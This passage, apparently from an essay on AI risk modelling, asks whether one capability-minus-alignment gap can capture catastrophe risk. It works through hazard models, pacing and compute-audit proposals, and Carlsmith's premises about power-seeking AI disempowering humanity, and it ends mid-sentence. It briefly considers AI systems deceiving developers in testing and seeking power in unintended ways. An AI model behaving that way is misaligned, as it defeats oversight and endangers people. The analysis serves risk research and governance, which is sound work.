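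If the mechanism is real, it also limits how much stronger models can speed up safety research. An AI system might produce a thousand proposed alignment methods in a week, but they add to safety knowledge only once someone knows which ones work. Using another AI to check them would be quicker, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. In Gan's terms, the yield would rise with capability only until human checking became the bottleneck. After that, better models would raise the protection required faster than the protection available.

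## When a single gap variable is enough, and when it is not

Whether one number can replace capability and alignment depends on what people want to use it for. There are three separate demands a modeller might make of a gap variable:

- The gap fixes current risk. Two situations with the same gap have the same hazard.
- The gap fixes its own future. Two situations with the same gap today will also have the same gap next year.
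- Equal changes have equal effects. Closing the gap by a given amount lowers total risk equally, whether capability falls or alignment improves.

A single gap variable is enough for a regulator who only checks whether today's hazard is above a limit, provided the gap determines current risk. A forecaster also needs the gap's current value to determine its future values. A government choosing between a pause and a larger safety budget needs equal changes in the gap to have equal effects, whether they come from slowing capability or advancing alignment.

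The models described so far were not published with answers to these questions, so we derived the answers below from their published equations. Because most of the numbers in those equations are assumptions, the answers apply to the models and may not hold for real AI systems.

### Current risk

The difference between a capability score and an alignment score depends on the arbitrary units of each scale, but that is not a reason to reject every gap variable. A modeller can first rescale either score, stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others, as long as higher scores stay higher. A single gap variable is enough if some rescaling of this kind produces a difference that determines the hazard.

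The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out the general theory, called conjoint measurement, in 1964. It applies to any outcome that depends on two factors, even if nobody knows how to measure either one, and requires only a ranking of the outcomes for many combinations of the factors. If the ranking meets certain conditions, the two factors can be put on scales so that the outcome depends only on the sum of their values. When the factors work in opposite directions, as capability and alignment do, the sum becomes a difference.

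One check is that a model that is more dangerous than another when both are poorly aligned must also be more dangerous when both are well aligned. Another is that improvements in alignment must offset added danger consistently. Suppose one improvement exactly cancels the danger added by moving from this year's models to next year's, and would also exactly cancel the danger added by the following year's step. Then any other improvement in alignment that cancels one of those steps must also cancel the other.

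Nobody can rank real combinations of capability and alignment by their chance of catastrophe. But a hazard equation implies a complete ranking, so it is possible to test the equation. Let the hazard be a smooth function $f(C, A)$ of capability and alignment, and let $f_C$ and $f_A$ be the rates at which it changes with each. The ratio $|f_C/f_A|$ is the local exchange rate, meaning the amount of alignment that offsets a small unit of capability. Some rescaled gap fixes the hazard only if

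$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial C\,\partial A}\,\ln\left|\frac{f_C}{f_A}\right| = 0$$

To see why, suppose the hazard depends only on a rescaled difference $u(C) - v(A)$. The exchange rate is then $u'(C)/v'(A)$, and its logarithm is a term in $C$ minus a term in $A$, so differentiating the logarithm once in $C$ and once in $A$ gives zero. Conversely, if this mixed derivative is zero everywhere and neither $f_C$ nor $f_A$ is ever zero, the hazard depends only on such a difference. A single gap variable therefore allows the exchange rate to change as systems get stronger, but only by the same factor at every level of alignment.

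### Models that multiply

Any model that multiplies a capability term by an alignment term passes this test. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard is proportional to $T^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$, where $T$ is the level of technology and $x$ is the share of possible consumption that society doesn't give up for safety. The exchange rate between them is $\alpha x/\beta T$. Doubling $T$ halves this rate at any value of $x$, so a gap variable can determine the hazard.

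Luce and Narens (1983) observe that products like this are the usual form in classical physics and that the zero and unit of their logarithms remain arbitrary. A gap of zero therefore has no special meaning, and even a gap that fully determines the hazard can't show that alignment has "caught up" with capability.

If a model passes the test, some gap works for it, but others may not. In an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, spending a constant fraction of output on safety holds risk constant only in the "knife-edge" case where risk doesn't depend on the size of the economy. Outside that case, the plain ratio of safety spending to output is the wrong gap, although a weighted log gap can still work.

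A single gap variable is also enough for the probability tree in Growiec and Prettner. It multiplies the chance that transformative AI arrives and takes over by the chance that its goals are wrong from the start or can't be corrected later. If the first factor represents capability and the second represents alignment, the logarithm of the probability of doom is the sum of their logarithms.

A single gap variable is enough for Gan's hazard if state hazard is the only source of danger. The gap is then $\ln h(F) - S$, where $h(F)$ is the unprotected state hazard at capability $F$ and $S$ is safety knowledge. Capability has to be rescaled as $\ln h(F)$ because a linear scale gives the wrong hazard between the ends of the index. Since $\ln h(F)$ rises by 7.1 over the whole index, using $7.1F - S$ gives the right hazard at both ends. Halfway up, however, $\ln h(F)$ has already risen by 4.4 rather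 than 3.55, so the linear formula gives only about 42 percent of the true hazard.

Step hazard breaks the gap, because in Gan's scenario a company at full pace faces twice the hazard of one that has paused with the same systems and knowledge. If $p$ is the company's pace as a fraction of the full-speed pace at that capability, the hazard is

$$\lambda = h(F)\,(1 + p)\,e^{-S}$$

A modeller could add $\ln(1+p)$ to the gap and still have one number. But calculating it would require three inputs, and a comparison of capability with alignment provides only two. The missing input is pace, the one that a slowdown policy changes.

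### Misuse

Better alignment doesn't reduce every danger from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki keep misalignment and misuse separate because a system can serve a harmful purpose while doing exactly what its user asks. They argue that merging the two would hide their different causes and the different opportunities to intervene. The derivative test is a mathematical version of that objection.

Suppose the monthly hazard is

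$$\lambda = 0.04\,e^{C-A} + 0.01\,e^{2C}$$

The first term is the hazard from misalignment, and the second is the hazard from misuse that alignment doesn't reduce. When $C$ and $A$ are both 0, the total hazard is 0.05. When both are 1, the gap $C - A$ is still zero, but the total hazard is 0.114, because the misuse term rises from 0.01 to 0.074 while the misalignment term stays at 0.04.

Could a different scale for alignment fix this? The exchange rate in this example is

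$$\left|\frac{f_C}{f_A}\right| = 1 + \tfrac12 e^{C+A}$$

Raising capability from 0 to 1 multiplies the exchange rate by 1.57 if alignment is 0, but by 1.99 if alignment is 1. Because these factors differ, no rescaling of capability or alignment will produce a gap that determines the hazard by itself.

The result changes if misuse grows as $e^C$, at the same rate as misalignment. The hazard is then

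$$\lambda = e^{C}\left(0.04\,e^{-A} + 0.01\right)$$

This is a product, so a single gap works if alignment is rescaled to reflect its diminishing returns. On the new scale, the first unit of alignment offsets 0.70 units of capability and the second offsets 0.47. However much alignment improves, it can never offset more than $\ln 5$, or about 1.61 units, because the misuse remains. If misuse instead stays fixed at 0.01 however capable systems become, the original gap $C - A$ works without rescaling.

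So a gap variable can still work when alignment doesn't affect some of the danger. In this family of equations, it fails when that danger and misalignment grow with capability at different rates, and nobody has measured either rate.

A single gap variable fails more seriously if better alignment makes misuse easier. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may be more useful to a criminal, unless its developers have trained it to refuse. Improving alignment could then lower the hazard where misalignment is the main danger and raise it where misuse is. This would violate even the simple requirement that a change that raises the hazard in one setting raises it in all of them.

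The models that pass the test do so partly because they leave out some risks. Gan covers only misalignment, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their focus on AI takeover ignores accidents and deliberate misuse. Adding a misuse term would require an assumption about how fast it grows, and a single gap variable would remain valid under only some of the possible assumptions.

### The future path of the gap

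A gap that determines current risk may still be a poor predictor of next year's risk. If the hazard is $0.01\,e^{C-S}$ a month, where $C$ is capability and $S$ is safety knowledge, current risk depends only on the gap $C-S$. In one world, both quantities are 0, so systems are weak and researchers know little about making them safe. In another, both are 3. The gap is zero in both worlds, so the hazard is 0.01 a month in both.

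Suppose capability rises by 0.1 a month in both worlds. If researchers add 0.05 a month to safety knowledge regardless of which systems they have, both gaps widen at the same rate. The table shows the gap after a year under this assumption and three others.

| How safety knowledge grows | Gap in the world with weak systems | Gap in the world with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| By 0.05 a month | 0.60 | 0.60 |
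| Faster with stronger systems | 0.24 | −1.56 |
| By 0.05 a month, but old knowledge loses value | 0.75 | 2.10 |
| Faster with stronger systems, and old knowledge loses value | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the safety yield is $0.05(1 + C)$, so researchers in the world with strong systems learn four times as fast at the start. A year later, the monthly hazard is 0.0127 in one world and 0.0021 in the other, a sixfold difference between worlds that a single gap variable would not distinguish.

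The third row uses a constant yield and the loss term from Gan's equations. Each one-unit gain in capability removes 39 percent of old knowledge. The world with strong systems has more knowledge to lose, so its gap widens faster.

In the last row, the two effects cancel. Safety knowledge grows by $0.05(1 + C) - 0.05S$ a month, which equals $0.05(1 + \text{gap})$. The gap's current value is then enough to predict its future, but only because the two rates happen to be equal.

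Gan's main scenario does not meet this requirement even though its safety yield is constant, because capability research accelerates. A company at the start of the index with no safety knowledge has the same state hazard as a company that is on schedule at the halfway point with an $S$ of 4.42. If both then follow the full-speed timetable and learn at the usual rate, the first company's state hazard rises by 12 percent over the next month and the second's by 73 percent.

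Government policy can also make the same gap lead to different futures. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard can rise and later fall as a richer society gives up more consumption for safety. Many hazard levels therefore occur twice, with the same gap each time, once while the danger is still growing and once after it has peaked.

### Equal changes from either side

If the gap determines both current risk and its own future, a one-off change of a given size in the gap has the same effect whether it comes from alignment or capability, because the gap and the risk then follow the same path. If the gap doesn't determine its own future, changing alignment can produce very different results from changing capability, even when the gap initially changes by the same amount.

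For a company halfway up Gan's index, adding $\ln 2$ to its safety knowledge halves its current state hazard and all its later hazards. Setting its capability back by about 1.4 months also halves its current state hazard, but the company will still build the stronger systems later. If it regains the lost capability at the same pace as before, the extra 1.4 months of safety research lower those later hazards by only about 11 percent.

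Real policies could have other side effects that the equation leaves out. For example, a company that slows down could lose its lead to a less careful rival.

### How the models compare

The table applies the three demands to the main hazard and probability models. In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, the variable is the launch risk itself, and only safety work changes it.

| Model | Gap fixes current risk | Gap fixes its own future | Equal changes have equal effects |
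|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, risk from the level of technology | yes, as a weighted log gap | no, because the hazard can rise and then fall | no, because slower technology can also prolong the danger |
| Growiec and Prettner, probability tree | yes | not modelled | yes for the probability of doom, no for the economy |
| Gan, state hazard only | yes, after rescaling capability | no | no |
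| Gan, state and step hazard | no, because the hazard depends on pace | no | no |
| Bostrom, constant safety progress | yes | yes | only one side changes |
| Bostrom, several phases | yes | no, because progress depends on the phase | only one side changes |
| Example with misuse growing as $e^{2C}$ | no | depends on the growth rates assumed | no |

In most of these models, the gap is enough to determine current risk. Bostrom's simplest version is the only one in which the current gap also determines the future gap, because it holds the rate of safety progress constant and leaves out capability growth. A gap variable is therefore much easier to defend as a description of current risk than as a forecast.

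### The case for one number

People who use a single gap variable can accept all of this and still have good reasons to keep using it. Every model has errors, and a more detailed one may be worse if nobody knows its parameters.

Adding misuse to the model raises the number of parameters from three to five. A model of misalignment alone needs the starting hazard and the effects of capability and alignment on the logarithm of that hazard. Misuse adds its own starting level and growth rate. With no AI catastrophes to learn from, the modeller would have to guess all five.

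As a statistical rule of thumb, leaving out a real effect improves estimates on average if the effect is smaller than the standard error with which the modeller could measure it. Suppose that omitting misuse makes the log of the hazard wrong by 0.2, but the modeller can measure the effect of misuse from the available evidence only with a standard error of about 0.5. The estimate would then usually be more accurate if it left misuse out.

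A gap can also be accurate for small changes in capability and alignment. In the misuse example, the exchange rate at the starting point is 1.5, so a sensible local gap is $C - A/1.5$. If capability rises by 0.1 and alignment by 0.15, this gap stays the same and the true hazard changes by only about 0.5 percent. If capability rises by 1 and alignment by 1.5, the gap also stays the same, but the true hazard nearly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.098.

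How long a local gap stays useful depends on how quickly capability advances. Suppose each unit of capability adds 1 to the log of unprotected hazard. At the speeds in Gan's scenario, the first unit takes nearly five months and the last takes about three weeks. A gap fitted at the start might work for several months, but near the end the modeller would have to refit it often.

A single gap variable also helps with communication and theory. Legislators can understand a claim that the gap has widened more easily than a set of coupled equations, and Sienicki and Sienicki use their gap to organise questions about control.

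In theoretical work, a single variable can lead to unusually general results. The simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner makes the hazard a function of one variable, the overall state of technology, which covers both dangerous and protective inventions. Their conclusion that faster progress never raises cumulative risk then holds for any continuous hazard function, whether it rises, falls or does both. They would have had to assume much more to reach the same conclusion with two variables.

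But the result applies only if every influence on the hazard speeds up together. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is technology multiplied by a protective factor that falls as $(1+t)^{-2}$. The following three cases start with the same gap and the same hazard. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology and protection both develop twice as fast, the chance of survival rises to 37 percent. If technology alone speeds up, to $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative hazard becomes infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

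The case for a single gap variable is therefore stronger when a modeller expects random measurement error. The errors in the misuse example are systematic, because the local gap understates the hazard by more as systems become more capable. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the formula itself is wrong.

### Risk as the single number

Defenders of the gap can also reply that risk is already one number. Whatever the hazard depends on, anyone can take its logarithm and call the result the gap. This gap determines current risk by definition.

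The reply is correct, but the resulting gap is not much use as an input. To calculate it, a modeller has to know capability, alignment, the amount of misuse, the pace of development and the equation that connects them. A gap variable was attractive because a modeller could get the risk by comparing two measurements. This gap saves no work, since the modeller has to calculate the risk first.

A risk figure also does not determine what will happen next or what people should do. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the same remedy can work much better in one case than in another, even when the probability of doom is nearly the same in both.

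If researchers found a way to make every AI system with good initial goals open to later correction, the probability of doom would fall from 19 to 12.5 percent in the scenario where all four probabilities in the tree are 0.5. It would fall from 20 to 9 percent in the scenario where transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over. A government that knew only the initial probabilities of doom, 19 and 20 percent, could not tell that the discovery would reduce the risk much more in the second scenario.

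For some purposes, the risk figure is still the right number to use. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap on monthly risk, for example, requires only an estimate of that risk to compare with the cap. A regulator can enforce it without agreeing with the company about how much of the danger comes from capability, poor alignment or misuse. But if the company exceeds the cap, both need to know which of the three to change.

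## What happens when decisions are based on the gap

A company that has to narrow the gap can slow its capability research, put more into alignment, or do both. Two policies that narrow the gap by the same amount may leave different levels of risk. Companies may also change their behaviour once a rule depends on the measured gap.

### Slowing capability or speeding up alignment

The difference is clearest if safety research produces no knowledge. In Gan's scenario, moving customers' computing power to safety research would then leave the probability of catastrophe unchanged. Cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the probability by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at every dangerous level of capability and learn nothing in the extra time.

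A 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability by 4.7 points even if the research were useless. Computing power quadruples during the pause, so the company then passes through the dangerous later levels faster. This result depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard rises in proportion to speed. If moving faster raises the hazard by more than that, the same pause could increase risk.

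When safety research does work, the two approaches can be nearly interchangeable. In his paper on allocating computing power, Gan compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At the budget he tests, the best schedule that takes only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best tested schedule that also cuts capability research. Which source is better depends on how much customers would gain from the finished systems. If they would gain a lot, delay loses more of that benefit, so it is better to take the computing power from customers.

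### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project set out four options for slowing, or "pacing", American AI development in August 2026. Each one controls a different quantity.

| Option | Quantity controlled | Example | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | capability of the best models | all computing power serves customers | companies can stockpile training data for later |
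| Minimum shares | division of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | most of the delay comes at low capability |
| Older research models | models that help with AI research | only models that finished training at least nine months ago | auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | assessed existential risk | 1% per company per month | assessors may be wrong or biased |

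The group suggests starting with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and later choosing either minimum shares or older research models. It considers the risk limit the best option if regulators can make it work, because the pace of progress is only a proxy for danger. One advantage of the restriction on research models is that it slows progress most if AI is greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect it to have little effect.

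By November the proposal had changed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) ask companies to log all their computing jobs, classify them and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Companies would then limit the share of computing that goes to capability research. In one example this share falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid, AI-driven progress by a year. They expect this delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

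The August version required companies to publish their safety work, so it didn't have to separate safety research from capability research. The November version does separate them, and it counts any job that advances capability as capability research, even if the job also improves safety. This prevents companies from relabelling capability work as safety work, but it could also discourage useful alignment research that advances capability.

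If a rule only delayed the training of new models, researchers could keep improving their algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a "software overhang". These improvements could produce a burst of progress when training resumed, or rivals could steal them. A gap measured only by comparing released models with current safety methods would not include them.

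Lifland also distinguishes unconditional rules, such as a fixed cap throughout the takeoff, from conditional ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a conditional rule that would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encourage companies that cross them to move resources to safety or to wider use of existing AI. A gap variable could trigger such a rule, but errors in the variable would then affect when companies had to slow down.

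### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

Governments want to limit both danger and delay. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling limits the total hazard from three companies to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each company. A deadline requires every capability milestone to arrive within 12 months of its full-speed date, because a foreign rival might otherwise take the lead.

The final model's unprotected state hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so the companies need 4.05 units of safety knowledge by the end. With all computing power on safety research, they would gain at most 0.236 units a month at the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example. The minimum learning time is therefore

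$$\frac{4.05}{0.236} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}$$

The 18-month takeoff plus the permitted delay gives 30 months. If research were less than $17.2/30 \approx 0.57$ times as productive as the fitted value, no policy could keep both promises. This ratio is a lower bound on the productivity needed, because it assumes that no computing power goes to developing the final model.

Gan shows that a productivity of 0.69 is enough for a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the companies use all their computing power for safety research, and capability does not advance. Their computing power quadruples in that time. Because research speed depends on the amount of computing power used, not its share of the total, they can then repeat the original 18-month path with 12.5 percent of their computing power instead of 50, and use the rest for safety research.

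At a productivity of 0.69, the year of learning produces 1.96 units of knowledge and the later development period produces 2.78. The total of 4.74 is higher than 4.05 because the companies must also offset the step hazard of advancing at full speed, which doubles the final hazard. This policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They would get no services for the first 30 months, so their loss over the first two years would be 100 percent.

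Better evidence about research productivity would greatly reduce the loss of services needed to keep the promise. If regulators could rule out a productivity below the fitted value, a policy of this kind could keep the loss as low as 4.1 percent of five-year services, with only 7.5 months of initial learning. For productivity values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy works. If half of the knowledge stops working over the takeoff, learn-then-replay works only if research is more productive than the fitted value.

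The ceiling alone is a weak guarantee. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

The deadline depends on how fast a rival could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival country that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. The rival has less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the US lead but probably not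 eliminate it.

Gan finds that when a rival is racing, both a risk ceiling and a restriction to older research models lower the leading country's probability of catastrophe but raise the global probability. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when systems are very capable and the rival can catch up. Minimum computing shares spread the delay more evenly. A regulator who watched only the gap between domestic capability and domestic safety knowledge would miss the rival's contribution to the risk.

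### Fixed dates or fixed risk

Gan's equation for capability doesn't include safety knowledge. So if a regulator fixes the shares, capabilities arrive on the same dates whether safety research succeeds or fails, and only the risk changes.

Under a ceiling, a company has to slow down until it has enough safety knowledge. This puts a fixed limit on the hazard, but the dates depend on how productive the research is.

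| Productivity relative to the fitted value | Longest delay under fixed shares | Longest delay under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 25 months |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 52 months |

Gan compares this choice to one in environmental economics, where a tax fixes the price of pollution but not its amount, and a quota does the reverse. A limit on a gap variable would work like the ceiling, so a government that adopted one would accept a delay of unknown length. If it couldn't tolerate that delay, it would probably relax the limit just when research was going badly.

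A monthly ceiling doesn't always lower the total probability of catastrophe either. When Gan retunes the rules for ten versions of how safety research works, minimum shares lower the probability in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling lowers it by as much as 74 points in some versions but raises it by as much as 24 in others. A ceiling causes delay late, when the systems in use are already dangerous, so unproductive research can add more exposure than it removes.

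### How long it takes to catch up

At the end of the full-speed path, the companies have 1.55 units of safety knowledge, 2.5 short of the 4.05 they need. How long they would take to make up the shortfall depends on how they use their computing power.

| Use of computing power | Knowledge gained per month | Months to close the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 0.043 | 58 |
| Usual shares, with 5% for safety | 0.086 | 29 |
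| Capability research share moved to safety | 0.186 | 13 |
| All for safety | 0.236 | 11 |

Alignment can be 29 months behind or 11 months behind for the same systems and the same knowledge, depending on the budget. The backward-looking lag is about 2.6 months, because the required protection rises so steeply near the end. By Gan's equations, 1.55 units would have been enough for the systems that existed that much earlier.

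These figures also don't show whether it is safe to wait. Suppose the companies stop just short of the final milestone and put everything into safety research while their systems keep running. The state hazard starts at 0.60 a month, so the probability of catastrophe during the 11 months of learning would be about 90 percent. At the usual research share, catastrophe would be almost certain during the 29 months. If the companies produced the same 2.5 units at the start of the takeoff, with everything on safety, the risk would be less than 1 percent. A regulator using the lag as a guide would therefore need to act well before the shortfall appeared.

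### When better safety leads to more risk-taking

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can happen in AI if developers respond to an alignment advance by deploying earlier or spending less on other precautions.

Gan traces one of his conditions to *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Damon Binder posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. Bostrom's rule for when to launch is of the same kind. In a simple version, the danger of waiting comes from other catastrophes, which strike at a rate $w$ a year, and the risk of deploying falls at a continuous rate $k$ a year. A developer who wants the best chance of avoiding any catastrophe should deploy when the deployment risk reaches

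$$p^* = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

If $w$ is 0.01 and $k$ is 0.19, the threshold is 5 percent. A developer whose system starts at 40 percent waits about 11 years. If an alignment advance halves the starting risk to 20 percent, the developer waits about 7 years and still deploys at 5 percent. The total probability of catastrophe falls from about 15 to 12 percent, because there is less time for something else to go wrong. Deploying earlier is sensible here, but a forecaster who expected the advance to halve the risk at deployment would be wrong.

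Competition makes compensation more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each developer has some capability and chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 to 1, the chance that its AI will be safe if it finishes first. Precautions slow a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus $s$ wins.

Suppose two developers know each other's capability. The leader's advantage is $\Delta$, and $e$ measures how much each developer dislikes losing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to the loser, and a disaster is worth nothing to either. The follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. This is worthwhile if

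$$s - \Delta > (1 - e)s$$

The leader can therefore keep its safety level at $\Delta/e$ without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With $\Delta = 0.3$ and $e = 0.5$, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent.

The same reasoning shows how an alignment advance could backfire. If a method removed a fifth of the danger at every safety level and nobody changed their behaviour, the risk would fall to 32 percent. But a rushed victory would then be less likely to end in disaster, so the follower would have more reason to cut corners. To stay ahead, the leader would have to lower its safety level from 0.6 to 0.35, and the risk would rise to 52 percent. In this example, the method would have to remove more than about 43 percent of the danger to make the race safer than it was without it.

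In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also models competition, this time among three companies in his takeoff scenario. Each company gains from arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under the takeoff model's equations, it would fall to about 46 percent if the companies kept their old pace. Instead, they speed up, probably because extra safety knowledge makes each month of delay less valuable.

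A common rule on research shares reduces the probability to 4.1 percent in the same model. The rule also lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 69 months, so the comparison doesn't hold speed constant. It still shows why forecasters should specify whether developers can speed up in response to better alignment, since a binding rule that fixes their pace would prevent this.

Companies' precautions appear to depend on their rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This doesn't show that alignment advances have made companies less careful, and OpenAI has also paused its largest training run to improve security, at considerable cost. But a model that treats safety effort as fixed leaves out the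 possibility that companies will relax or strengthen their precautions.

### When the index becomes a target

A measure can become less informative once people have a reason to improve their score on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company could narrow the reported gap without reducing the danger by making its models look less capable, making them look better aligned, or moving dangerous work where the measure doesn't cover it.

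The choice of capability measure affects which loopholes are available. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 using pretraining perplexity to track the pace of development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text during its initial training, and lower values mean better predictions. A limit on this measure could encourage companies to seek gains from later training or better tools, which it would not capture.

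A company can game the gap without lying. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model that differ only slightly, tests them all and submits the one with the narrowest gap. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this version will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, half of that advantage is measurement error. The company may believe it chose the safest version, but the regulator will still overestimate how safe that version is.

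The AI Futures Project proposes countermeasures for each quantity it wants to control:

- For capability scores, regulators would keep some tests private, and auditors would evaluate internal models as well as public ones.
- For the customers' share of computing power, companies would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise they could disguise capability research as customer service.
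- For the safety share, companies would have to publish their work, and the requirement would start low enough that little harm would follow if they spent it all on capability.

But publishing safety research could make it less relevant to a company's most dangerous systems, because the company may keep its newest algorithms out of the experiments to protect its secrets. The group would therefore let auditors approve exceptions, while making sure that the company still published any capability advance.

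The November proposal replaces most of this publication with audits of computing jobs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) warn that companies could misclassify capability work or use outside computing power without explicit deception. They suggest publishing descriptions of a random sample of about 30 projects that a company says don't advance capability. Companies would report in documents that carry legal liability, so that executives would have a reason to check the figures themselves.

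Dean and Larsen think that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade them. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap might really use 21 percent for capability research. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power in Gan's equation, so the company's research would go about 18 percent faster than it would at 15 percent. That would weaken the rule but leave most of the slowdown in place.

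A risk limit is harder to satisfy with cosmetic changes, but it gives more power to whoever chooses and influences the assessors. The AI Futures Project notes that a hostile government could use biased risk estimates to punish one company, whereas a rule on computing shares would apply to every company equally. Corruption would also be easier to expose under a computing rule, because auditors could check the disputed jobs against the company's records.

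## Models that keep the components separate

A rule based on one number can't account for what that number leaves out. Modellers can avoid this problem by keeping capability and alignment separate. Some describe catastrophe as a series of events, with alignment as its own step. AI companies' safety rules instead match each dangerous capability with specific safeguards.

### Carlsmith's six premises

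*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, presents the best-known model of the first kind. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that plan with a realistic picture of how power would help them. Carlsmith breaks the danger into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

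| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
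| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Alignment enters mainly through the third premise, which compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system rather than the progress of two fields, as a gap variable does.

Carlsmith's 40 percent reflects reasons for both a higher and a lower estimate. Developers choose systems by their measured behaviour and don't directly control their objectives, so he expects full alignment to be very difficult. But the premise requires only that systems behave well in the situations they will actually meet. Ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless a system deceives its developers, and companies have reasons, such as liability and public anger, to avoid releasing something dangerous.

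Whether a system meets that standard also depends on how capable it is and how tightly people constrain it. The tree therefore separates the steps of a scenario more clearly than it separates capability from alignment.

Halving the third probability would halve the total, to 2.6 percent. Alignment research would probably change other premises as well. If it lowered the probability of the third premise to 30 percent, the total would be 3.9 percent. If better tests also persuaded some companies to hold back dangerous systems, lowering the fourth probability to 50 percent, the total would be 3.0 percent. A modeller has to make both changes by hand, because the calculation doesn't adjust one probability when another changes.

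In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, but shorter timelines alone can't account for it. With his other original figures unchanged, the product would be only 7.9 percent even if the powerful systems were certain to arrive. He must also have raised his probability for a later premise, or for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He had originally allowed an extra percentage point or two for those catastrophes.

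Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Even so, the tree shows where people disagree. A group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, later put the overall probability at about 1 percent. They gave the fifth premise a probability of 5 percent, while Carlsmith gave it 40 percent. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether humanity could contain a disaster that had already begun. A measure of how far alignment trails capability would not have shown this.

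### The multiple-stage objection

Multiplying many probabilities makes the result sensitive to small errors in each one. Six steps at 80 percent each give $0.8^6$, or 26 percent, while six steps at 90 percent give 53 percent. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious at every step can halve the result even if each estimate looks reasonable.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the danger with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent.

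Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable. His more likely mistake was not asking what he would believe about Trump after four successes. Each success is evidence that the forecaster's assumptions were wrong, so it should raise the estimates for the remaining stages.

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, all six steps are certain to happen. In the other, each has a 60 percent chance. Viewed separately and in advance, every step has a probability of 80 percent. But the chance that all six happen is

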